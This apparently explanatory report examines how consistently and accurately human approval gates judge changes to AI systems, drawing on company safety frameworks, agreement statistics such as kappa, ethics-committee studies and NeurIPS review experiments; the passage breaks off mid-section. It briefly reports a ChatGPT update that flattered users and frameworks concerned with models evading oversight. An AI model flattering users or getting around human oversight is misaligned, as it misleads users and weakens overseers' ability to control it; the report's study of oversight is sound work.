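# How reliable human approval decisions are for changes to AI systems

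## What an approval gate is and how its reliability is measured

Companies that build AI systems change them constantly, and some of these changes must pass an approval gate, a point where a change cannot go ahead until a named person or group has approved it. In this report, a "change" is any modification of an AI system that someone submits to a gate. It may be a new model, further training of an existing one, an edit to the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, an altered safeguard, or new code, much of which is now written by AI.

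People set up approval gates to stop harmful changes without stopping too many good ones. Very few studies have measured how well human approvers do this for changes to AI systems. There is a longer record for research ethics committees, scientific peer review and staged product development, because investigators in those fields could give the same proposal to several reviewers or see how approved projects turned out. Studies in all of these fields use the same few statistics, some of which are very misleading when harmful proposals are rare.

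### Advice, tests and monitoring

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on AI systems that write software, distinguishes advisory reviews from effective gates. In an advisory review, a change can still run after the reviewer rejects it. An effective gate connects the decision to a point of enforcement, so that a rejection changes what can happen next.

Large companies often have both advisers and an approval gate, and the advice informs the decision at the gate. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group examines the safeguards on models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI explained when it revised its rules that the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects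 those recommendations, so the leadership's decision is the gate. The outside experts who review risk reports for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are also advisers. They can publish their disagreement, and Anthropic hopes their judgments will weigh heavily with the public and its own staff, but the company can go ahead over their objections.

Monitoring after release differs from an approval gate. In an account of its responsibility work, Google (2026) describes launch reviews separately from the continuous monitoring that follows, in which staff and automated systems check user feedback and usage logs. Monitoring can lead to a withdrawal, but only after users have encountered the problem. It is also often the only way to find out whether an approval was right.

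Automated tests are harder to separate from gates, because some of them can stop a change without a human decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, distinguishes safety tests that could block a launch from tests of behaviors like deception, which the company had used more to track progress. Approvers see the results of both kinds. Someone also has to decide what to do when a test result conflicts with an expert's unease, and that decision is part of the gate. The reliability of the tests is separate from how reliably people act on the results.

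### Which changes meet a gate, and who decides

The release of a new model has the clearest gate. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow from it. An exception applies when Anthropic finds that AI risk across the industry is high but wants to proceed, and a major part of its argument is that its own models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must then both approve the risk report. These reports come out every three to six months, not with each model, so the officer is also responsible for approving individual decisions in between.

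At OpenAI, the leadership decides, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when it rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time (*Path to Astra*). The framework may soon change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, with the Preparedness Framework still the foundation.

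Google is less specific about who makes the decision. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. For models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also requires an "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before release. The framework does not identify who sits on that body. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update overall but called its governance section thin and criticised its reliance on internal judgment.

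Companies use many models internally before releasing them to customers, and approval gates cover this internal use less consistently. Google requires a decision before "high-risk" internal use when a model reaches its thresholds for automating AI research or evading oversight, but not when the concern is misuse by outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use in some cases, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review process before internal deployment. Anthropic has also promised that its risk reports will revisit certain internal deployments made since the previous report and discuss whether the decisions still look reasonable given what has emerged since. This would check approvals against later evidence, but the company would be reviewing its own decisions.

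An approval gate can apply during training, before there is a finished model to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model's attempts earn higher or lower scores, and "frontier" means among the most capable.) According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, several senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety argument, and each could veto the run. OpenAI had begun following these recommendations but expected to adjust them.

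Updates to a model already in use are more common than new models, and the first decision about them is often whether they need a full review. Google asks whether a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performance, and whether the increase could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the earlier version's risk. It repeats the full assessment of dangerous capabilities only if both answers are yes. A wrong answer could let a harmful change through without any record of it at the main gate. For ordinary ChatGPT updates, OpenAI's 2025 account lists tests, expert trials and a small trial with users, but names no approver. The company promised afterwards to explicitly approve a model's behaviour at each launch.

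Prompt edits can happen much faster. When the faulty ChatGPT update turned out to flatter users, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the older model on Monday, and the full rollback took about a day. The same account does not identify anyone who approved the prompt edit. The companies' frameworks for severe risk focus on dangerous capabilities, so a prompt edit that changes only a model's tone or manners would probably not trigger them.

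In ordinary software practice, another engineer reads a proposed code edit (a "pull request") and decides whether to approve it before it joins the shared codebase. Anthropic's Risk Report lists such reviews among its "blocking interventions", along with the sandboxes that confine a model during training and testing.

Companies handle changes to safeguards differently. Google sends material updates of a safety case, the structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, back to its governance function. Anthropic commits to either keep its protections as its last risk report described them or track and report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Reporting a change after it is made is not an approval gate. Anthropic's board must, however, approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the Trust.

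A chief executive can also block a whole class of changes. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

### Consistency and accuracy

Two properties make up the reliability of a gate. Consistency is how far different reviewers, or the same reviewer at different times, decide alike on the same proposal. Accuracy is how far their decisions match what the proposal later turns out to deserve. A reviewer can fall short of accuracy in two directions. A false approval lets through a change that the reviewer should have stopped, and a false rejection stops a change that should have gone through. (Some gates allow a further answer, which leaves the change unresolved.)

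Consistency is much easier to measure than accuracy, because it requires only two reviewers and a set of proposals for both to judge. Measuring accuracy requires an independent way of knowing the right decision, which is harder to get for rejections than for approvals. An approved change runs, and its faults may come to light, so false approvals tend to surface as incidents. False rejections tend to go unnoticed because a rejected change usually never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have been fine.

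Disagreement between two reviewers sets a minimum for their error rates. If a change has one right answer and they disagree about it, one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of changes, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, an average of at least 10%. Their error rates can still be high when they usually agree, because both can be wrong about the same change.

The argument depends on there being a right answer, which is debatable for some AI changes. Two careful people may agree on every fact about a model and still differ on how much risk its benefits justify. Google says in its framework that its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Some disagreement at a gate will come from such differences in judgment, and better evidence would not remove it.

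Errors also differ in their source. Random error varies between reviewers and occasions, as when someone is tired, skims an appendix, or doesn't think of a particular misuse. Shared bias pushes reviewers in the same direction. They may have the same training, work under the same deadline, or depend on the same incomplete test summary. The flattering ChatGPT update was partly a case of shared bias, because OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery and everyone who relied on the test results lacked that information.

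A second reviewer helps a great deal against random error but hardly at all against shared bias. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, both will miss a harmful change only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If a shared bias makes them miss the same changes, both will miss a harmful change 30% of the time, the same rate as one reviewer alone.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

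The simplest measure of consistency is percentage agreement, the share of proposals on which two reviewers give the same answer. Its weakness is that two reviewers who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither reads the proposals.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is a correction for this. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement to expect by chance. Then

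kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe depends on the share of proposals that each reviewer approves. If one approves a share *a*, the other approves a share *b*, and their decisions are independent, both will approve with probability *a* × *b* and both will reject with probability (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*). Pe is the sum of the two. The denominator of the fraction is the largest possible agreement above chance, and the numerator is the agreement above chance that the reviewers reached. Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

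Jarmak gives an example meant for automated graders, but the same arithmetic applies to people. Two graders judge 100 items. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, with each grader failing 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the items. But each passes 90%, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.44. In Jarmak's second example, both graders pass everything. They agree 100% of the time, but chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and kappa is undefined.

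Kappa in this form suits yes-or-no decisions. Reviewers in many fields give scores instead, and there researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It rests on splitting the variation in scores into two parts: real differences between proposals, and differences between reviewers who scored the same proposal. In its simplest form,

intraclass correlation = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance within proposals)

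where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A value of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in scores comes from the proposals, and the remaining 20% from who happened to review them. At 0.2 those shares are reversed, and an applicant's score depends mostly on the draw of reviewers.

Some measures of reliability count a habitually harsh reviewer's low marks as error. Others ignore such constant differences and measure only whether reviewers rank the proposals alike. Agreement on ranking may be enough for a prize that goes to the top-ranked entry, but a gate with a fixed pass mark also needs reviewers to give similar scores, because a change that scores just above the mark with a lenient reviewer would fail with a harsh one.

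No version of the intraclass correlation can detect a bias that all reviewers share. If every reviewer scores every proposal two points too high, the differences between proposals and between reviewers stay the same, so the correlation does too.

### One hundred changes and two pairs of reviewers

An invented example shows how much consistency and accuracy can differ. A company has 100 proposed changes, 10 of them harmful. Ana and Ben review all of them separately. Each rejects three harmful changes and two harmless ones, and so approves seven of the ten harmful changes. The only change they both reject is a harmful one.

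Ana and Ben agree on 92 of the 100 changes, only slightly more than expected by chance. Each of them approves 95%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about 0.16.

Carla and Dev then review the same 100 changes. Each of them also rejects three harmful changes and two harmless ones, but they reject the same five. They agree on all 100 decisions, so their kappa is 1, even though both miss the same seven harmful changes.

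| | Ana and Ben | Carla and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, both approve | 86 | 88 |
| Harmless, only one rejects | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless, both reject | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful, both approve | 5 | 7 |
| Harmful, only one rejects | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful, both reject | 1 | 3 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 1 |

Each of the four reviewers gets 91 of the 100 decisions right, stops 30% of the harmful changes and wrongly rejects two harmless ones. The two pairs differ only in how much their members' mistakes overlap. If one rejection is enough to stop a change, Ana and Ben together stop five harmful changes and wrongly reject four harmless ones, while Carla and Dev stop three and wrongly reject two. Despite their low kappa, Ana and Ben make the better gate if letting a harmful change through does much more damage than delaying a harmless one.

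Approvers may therefore have a high kappa because they all judge changes correctly or because they all miss the same problems. Only information about the right answers can distinguish the two. A low kappa is easier to interpret, at least where right answers exist, because it means that at least one approver is making mistakes and that whether a change is approved depends partly on who reviews it.

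### Why rare harmful changes flatter a gate

Each of the four reviewers has an overall accuracy of 91%, but someone who approved all 100 changes without reading them would score 90%. Both figures are high because 90 of the changes were harmless, so approving them was correct. If only one of the 100 changes were harmful, approving all of them unread would be 99% accurate.

Agreement figures have the same problem. Take two reviewers who are a good deal better than Ana and Ben. Each stops 80% of harmful changes and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Keep their skill fixed and vary only how common harmful changes are:

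| Share of changes that are harmful | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 |

As harmful changes become rarer, percentage agreement rises and kappa falls steeply, even though the reviewers are the same in every row. Rising agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the review process is improving. Kappa falls because, when only 1% of changes are harmful, about six in seven of each reviewer's rejections are false alarms, and reviewers who err independently seldom wrongly reject the same change. So a kappa from one field does not transfer directly to another where bad proposals are more or less common, and a low kappa where harm is rare does not by itself prove that the reviewers are poor. The intraclass correlation also drops when proposals are more alike in quality, even if reviewers' scores for the same proposal vary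 as much as before.

The track record of approved changes is also an unreliable measure. Ana approves 95 changes, and 88 of them, or 93%, turn out harmless. With no gate, 90% would have been harmless. If only 1% of changes were harmful and Ana's skill stayed the same, 99.3% of the approved changes would be harmless, against 99.0% with no gate. Someone looking back over a year of approvals would see almost all successes either way, and could easily credit them to the review.

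A company needs to know what share of harmful changes its reviewers stop and what share of harmless changes they reject. The first is hard to estimate because harmful changes are rare. Jarmak illustrates this with a pool of 1,000 items: 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions would contain two defective items, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The alternative is to test reviewers on equal numbers of each kind, 40 in Jarmak's example, and then reweight the results to match the real mix. Even Ana's ten harmful changes are too few for a precise estimate. Stopping three of them gives a detection rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so Ana might miss nearly all harmful changes or catch most of them.

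## Ethics committees given the same study

In many countries, researchers who want to study people must first get approval from an ethics committee. They send it the study plan, called the protocol, along with the information sheets and consent forms that participants will see. These committees are called research ethics committees (RECs) in Britain and institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. A committee can approve a study, reject it, or give a provisional opinion, which means the researchers must make listed changes or answer its questions before it will approve the study.

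Many ethics committees review studies under the same rules, so an investigator can send one study to several of them and compare their decisions. The comparison shows how much a decision depends on which committee makes it.

### One application to twelve committees

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) reported the most realistic British test in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. They had designed a real trial, WHEAT, for premature babies who need blood transfusions. Some hospital units stop milk feeds during a transfusion and others continue them. Doctors do not know which practice carries the lower risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that kills about a third of the very premature babies who get it. The trial would randomly assign about 4,500 babies to one practice or the other.

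The researchers submitted the same application to 12 ethics committees, with help from the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the committees in England. The committees had agreed in advance that several of them would receive an identical study, but their members did not know which application it was. Four committee coordinators noticed the duplicates, and the HRA told them that these were part of the research.

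Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. Of the 66 possible pairs of committees, 27 contain one that approved and one that rejected, so two committees drawn at random would disagree about 41% of the time. If the application had one right answer, at least a quarter of the committees got it wrong. (A single application is not enough to calculate a meaningful kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance.)

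All three rejections were about consent. Staff would explain the trial to parents and then enrol the baby unless the parents opted out. One committee called this "recruitment without consent" and rejected the trial without asking the researchers for a reply. Another accepted that some studies could justify an opt-out, but thought this one did not. Four committees raised no concerns about the opt-out, according to the committee-by-committee record published by Gale and colleagues.

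One committee that eventually approved the trial first wrote that an opt-out approach did not seem ethical and that parents should opt in, which two of the rejecting committees also demanded. It relented after seeing more evidence. The researchers had standardised their written replies so that every committee got the same information, so this committee accepted much the same case that the other two rejected.

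The committees also asked for different changes. One wanted parents to have an opt-out form for their records, while another worried that asking parents to sign such a form might put pressure on them. One wanted the two-page information sheet rewritten in line with official guidance so that it covered everything relevant, while another found the same sheet too long. They agreed more on other points. No committee objected to taking the trial's data from existing electronic records, and 10 of the 12 objected to wording that suggested babies might be safer in the trial than outside it.

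The 41% figure probably overstates how much committees disagree about ordinary studies. The researchers had included four features meant to make trials cheaper and faster, such as opt-out consent, and refused to remove any of them when a committee challenged them. Most applicants would presumably give way. The two rejecting committees that had asked for opt-in consent would then probably have approved the trial, making the verdicts eleven to one and the disagreement rate 17%. But the committees would have approved different versions of the trial, some requiring parents to opt in and others only allowing them to opt out.

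The committees were also volunteers. The HRA asked 88 to take part, and 61 declined without giving reasons. Nobody knows whether the 27 that agreed were more careful or more alike than the rest.

### When committees know it is an exercise

The HRA also runs its own comparisons, called Shared Ethical Debates. For each one, it sends around 20 committees a real application that has already been reviewed, and the members know it is an exercise. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these debates.

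In one exercise, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave provisional opinions and six gave unfavourable ones. Two of them picked at random would disagree 51% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses. In the other exercise, 20 committees considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with their parents. They split 15 to 5, a disagreement rate of 39%. Trace and Kolstoe found no clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions had ended in different opinions.

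These splits are weaker evidence than WHEAT. The committees could not question the researchers, so they could reject a study partly over a doubt that a short answer might have settled. For example, two-thirds of the committees reviewing the herbal trial raised safety concerns that the researchers had tried to address in their documents. Some of the provisional opinions might also have become rejections after the researchers replied, as two did in WHEAT. Knowing about the exercise also seems to have changed how committees behaved, since some raised a great many points and others curiously few.

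Trace and Kolstoe also measured how far the committees discussed the same things. They sorted every comment in the minutes into themes, and called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees raised it (their tables also include themes at exactly half). Each committee then gets a consistency score:

score = top themes the committee raised / all themes the committee raised

Scores could range from 0, for a committee that raised no widely shared points, to 1, for a committee that raised only those. The average was 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes, and 0.32 for WHEAT, whose published minutes Trace and Kolstoe analysed in the same way. So in a typical review, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the themes were ones that most of the committees did not raise. Only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5.

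The scores show that committees spend much of their time on different matters, but they are a poor way to tell good committees from bad ones. One committee raised 13 of the 14 top themes on the sleep boxes but scored 0.35 because it also raised 24 others. Another raised only seven of the 14 but scored 0.44 because it raised fewer other themes. The score also drops when a committee notices a real flaw that the others missed.

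Panels disagree even within a single hospital, so differences between regions or institutions might explain only some of this. Severance Hospital in Seoul has several review panels that follow the same regulations. *The Blind Review* (Noh, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff there sent eight studies to several panels without telling the members it was a test. Staff chose studies on subjects where guidance was still unsettled, such as AI software and verbal consent. The panels agreed 44% of the time in 2010 and 48% in 2014 to 2018.

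Those figures look worse than the British ones partly because the panels had more answers to choose from. If one panel approved a study with minor changes and another deferred it for larger ones, that would count as a disagreement. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 71% for the later period. Staff separately scored each review, out of 60, on whether it covered the points they thought reviewers should notice. Panels with an expert averaged 28 and the others 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

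### The same verdict with different conditions

American trials that run at many hospitals offer more evidence, because researchers long needed approval from a board at each one. (Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health has required a single board for most multisite American studies it funds.) The boards were making real decisions about trials that were not designed to test them.

The verdicts are much more alike here. *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, a commentary by the law professor Robertson, quotes several cases. Green and colleagues described one of them in 2006. They had submitted an observational study to 43 medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and only one rejected it, as too risky. Two centres drawn at random would therefore disagree less than 5% of the time about whether the study could go ahead.

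However, they would handle it differently 44% of the time. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it an expedited review, and 31 sent it to the full board. Three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, and the process took 4,680 hours of staff time. Green and colleagues report that twelve sites requested provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

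Robertson also quotes a 2003 article in which McWilliams and colleagues described submitting one genetic study to 31 boards. The boards rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it an expedited review and 24 gave it a full one. Twenty-one required the agreement of the children who would take part, and ten did not.

Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, compared 16 boards that had reviewed the same trial of ventilator settings for patients with acute lung injury. One board waived the requirement for informed consent. Five allowed researchers to obtain consent by telephone, and three allowed them to enrol prisoners. All 16 hospitals were taking part in the trial, so the sample excluded any hospital whose board had refused approval. The comparison therefore could not have shown much disagreement over approval itself.

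Trace and Kolstoe, citing a 2007 article by Edwards, Stone and Swift among others, also say that committees tend to agree on the final opinion but often give different reasons for it. So for ordinary studies, committees usually reach the same verdict but ask for different things. Two of the three rejections in WHEAT came after the researchers had refused a condition, so WHEAT contradicts this less than it first seems to.

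But agreement on verdicts is less impressive when committees rarely reject anything. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* describes a 1984 account of one board at a large American teaching hospital. In one year, the board considered 168 new protocols and rejected none. It deferred 13 and approved nine of those after the researchers resubmitted them.

Most of such a board's work is setting conditions, and boards differ widely in how many they set. The National Academies also summarise a 1970s survey of 61 American institutions, in which 14% of boards modified every study they reviewed and 22% modified no more than a third. The boards were reviewing different studies, so some of this difference may have been justified. Most of the modifications concerned consent forms and procedures, but the forms were, on average, no more readable or complete afterwards.

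A count of approvals and rejections makes the committees look more consistent than they are. In the ventilator trial, the board that waived consent and the boards that required it all count as approving the study, but they gave patients very different protection.

### Tests with a known answer

To test whether committees approve the right studies, an investigator can send them one with faults built into it.

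In a 1982 study summarised by the National Academies, Goldman and Katz sent the same three protocols to 32 American ethics boards, of which 22 took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The boards were fairly consistent in objecting to the consent forms, but not in identifying what was wrong with them. According to the National Academies, "a substantial number" of boards approved the flawed designs, but the summary gives no figure and accounts of the study differ on this point.

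The chair of one board later disputed the whole test, arguing that judging a study's scientific design was not a board's job. If the chair was right, a board that approved a badly designed study had not necessarily made an error. Measuring a review's accuracy requires agreement about which problems it should catch, and these boards and their examiners did not agree on that.

People can reasonably differ about consent by telephone, but written rules give a standard for checking a board's decision. US federal regulations list basic elements that every consent form must contain, and Silverman and colleagues checked the 16 approved forms from the ventilator trial against the list. Thirteen of the boards had approved a form that lacked at least one element. Six of those forms lacked one element, and two lacked four.

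The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a harsher test. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that its investigators had invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reported that they based the device on a real surgical product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had earlier pulled from sale. The investigators kept the protocol vague and sent it to three independent boards, which review studies for outside companies.

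Two of the boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. One of its members later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, which described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe", asked only for minor edits, including a consent form that a ten-year-old could read, and then approved the trial by seven votes to none.

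The third board wrongly approved the device because it believed the investigators' false claim that the FDA had already cleared it for sale. The board recorded in its minutes that the device needed no risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. The board also never saw the animal results that one of the other boards had asked for.

The board that approved the trial voted unanimously, but so did one of the boards that turned the device down, so a unanimous vote did not show that the members were right. All three boards failed to question the researcher's forged CV and medical licence. ProPublica identified the board that approved the trial as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast later said it had mistakenly thought that its members' professional credentials protected the system well.

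One false approval out of three is too little data to estimate precisely how often boards make this mistake. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. The investigators also chose boards with light paperwork requirements, which may well have made an approval more likely. The test measured how boards cope with a determined liar, and a board that is easily deceived might still judge an honest proposal well.

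In the 1990s, a US advisory committee on radiation experiments re-examined 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people read the documents for each protocol and rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). According to the National Academies, 14% of the protocols got a 4 or a 5, and all of these involved more than minimal risk to participants. The original approvers may have been too lenient, but the ratings are only another group's opinion of the paperwork. The committee did not establish whether participants in these studies were harmed more than participants in the others.

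### Effectiveness is still unmeasured

Ethics committees exist to protect participants, but when Abbott and Grady reviewed the research on American boards in 2011, they found no study that measured how well the boards do this. Most research has addressed easier questions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) covered about 200 publications on ethics review. Just over half assessed committees' structures and procedures, and 31% looked at variation between committees. Only 13% compared reviews with existing standards or legislation.

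GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two federal agencies overseeing roughly 2,300 US boards check whether boards follow the regulations, but had not assessed whether their reviews protect study participants. The agencies also inspect few boards. One aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other, the FDA, averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. GAO pointed to two obstacles to assessing effectiveness. There are no validated measures of it, and boards are only one of several safeguards in a study, so it is hard to isolate their effect on participants.

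GAO recommended that the government bring experts together to find suitable measures and adopt them where appropriate. It suggested options including mock protocols, like those of Goldman and Katz, and peer audits of boards' decisions. The government then consulted SACHRP, its advisory committee on research protection. SACHRP (2023) recommended relying in the short term on inspections, accreditation and training, but admitted that these are proxies for effectiveness. It noted that well-trained members can still have too much work to review studies properly. It also asked for grants to study how to measure effectiveness.

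GAO's status notes, which run to December 2025, list its recommendation as implemented. Officials had held the discussions GAO wanted, including a public meeting in October 2024 on four possible approaches, but they had not put any of the four into practice.

### Whether committees need to agree

Some ethicists think that inconsistency between committees is acceptable, or even useful. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, describe a dilemma for anyone who regularly makes complicated moral decisions. A fixed, algorithm-like procedure guarantees consistency but leaves out many things that matter morally in a particular case. Discretion lets people consider those things but makes their decisions inconsistent. Friesen and colleagues compare ethics review with criminal sentencing, where fixed penalties and judicial discretion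 have similar advantages and drawbacks.

*Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, from the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, offers a different defence. When boards disagree, reasonable people can discuss why, and may reach something like a public consensus. Another possible justification is that boards should reflect local values. Robertson seems unconvinced by this one, asking whether people in Idaho are more susceptible to research risks than people in Arizona.

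The argument from discretion explains why a committee might accept opt-out consent in one trial and refuse it in another, but not why two committees should give different answers about the same trial, WHEAT. A defender could plausibly reply that committees may weigh the same considerations about opt-out consent differently, and that no one weighting is correct. But then whether the trial goes ahead depends on which committee gets the application, and nobody has argued that this is a good way to decide. Gale and colleagues say that such inconsistency "serves neither patients nor researchers well" and risks a breakdown in trust.

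The hope for a public consensus also depends on people finding out that committees disagree. In Britain, a study that runs at several hospitals goes to just one committee, so nobody normally learns what another would have decided. The Harvard proposal would address this by having boards routinely review each other's cases and open their decisions to public comment.

Some disagreements between committees involve mistakes that respect for moral disagreement does not excuse. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees differed over what counted as "storage" of human tissue under British law. That is a legal question, so some of them must have been wrong. Some must also have been wrong about the incomplete consent forms in the ventilator trial and about the FDA clearance that the invented device never had.

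Trace and Kolstoe cite a proposal to ask only for this kind of consistency. Overseers would make sure that committees apply the codes in the same way, and would leave the deeper ethical questions aside. Trace and Kolstoe agree that this consistency is easier to achieve, but they think committees will inevitably face the deeper questions because new research keeps raising them.

A single rule could make committees agree on those questions too, but if the rule was wrong, every committee would make the same mistake. Gale and colleagues want clearer guidance on opt-out consent, but suggest that deciding case by case may work better than rigid instructions from above. They also ask the HRA for a searchable record of past decisions, so that committees can see how others have handled an issue. Robertson would go a little further for low-level rules, setting a national default that a local board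 could depart from only deliberately. Committees could still disagree under either proposal, but they would be more likely to know they disagreed.

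## Peer review panels given the same paper

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers in the field to judge a paper before publishing it. This approval process, called peer review, handles far more proposals than a typical ethics committee, so organisers can put hundreds of papers through it twice and compare the decisions. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done this in two experiments.

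### The NeurIPS experiments

At NeurIPS, about three or four reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10. An area chair then weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. In 2014, the conference's organisers randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each of them to two separate committees. Two of those organisers, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed both reviews:

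| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers (74%) and split on 43 (26%).

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers and did not tell the committees about it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that both committees accepted 99 papers, both rejected 462, and they split on 203, or 23% of the total. Authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing their first reviews. Submissions to the conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but there was no sign that its decisions had become less consistent.

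The 2014 table gives a kappa of about 0.33. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and committee 2 accepted 26.5%, so they would agree by chance on 0.259 × 0.265 + 0.741 × 0.735, or 61.3%, of papers. They actually agreed on 74.1%, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same calculation for 2021 gives 0.34, or 0.31 without the withdrawn papers.

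In 2014, the two committees agreed on 74% of papers, but 101 of the 123 agreements were rejections. Each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, and the other rejected about half of them. In 2021, the other committee rejected 51% of the papers that one committee had accepted. Rejections were much more stable. A paper that one committee rejected had about an 18% chance of acceptance by the other in 2014, and a 15% chance in 2021.

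The 2014 figure for accepted papers is imprecise because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a rerun would have accepted between 38% and 62% of the same papers. The 2021 result, from a much larger sample, makes a true figure near half more believable.

### Why a more selective gate is more arbitrary

NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or other special attention. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists. If both had picked at random, they would have had about one in common.

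Area chairs also marked which of their decisions could easily have gone the other way, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could work out what would have happened if the conference had accepted fewer or more papers. The table below uses their figures, except for the disagreement rate in the first row and the kappas in the first and third rows, which are calculated from the counts of decisions.

| Papers counted as accepted | Share accepted | Papers the committees disagree on | Accepted papers the other committee would turn down | Kappa |
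|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for special attention | 3% | 5% | 89% | 0.08 |
| All accepted papers except borderline ones | 16% | 20% | 63% | 0.25 |
| All accepted papers | 23% | 23% | 51% | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers and near misses | 34% | 29% | 43% | 0.35 |

As acceptance standards get stricter, the committees disagree on fewer papers because they both reject nearly all of them. But which papers get accepted depends increasingly on who reviewed them.

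This happens because a paper's score depends partly on its quality and partly on which reviewers it gets. Outstanding papers are rare and good ones are common, so a very high cutoff lets in many good papers that happened to get generous reviewers. When a second committee reviews those papers, most of them fall below the cutoff. With a lower cutoff, more of the accepted papers are far enough above it to be accepted even with harsh reviewers.

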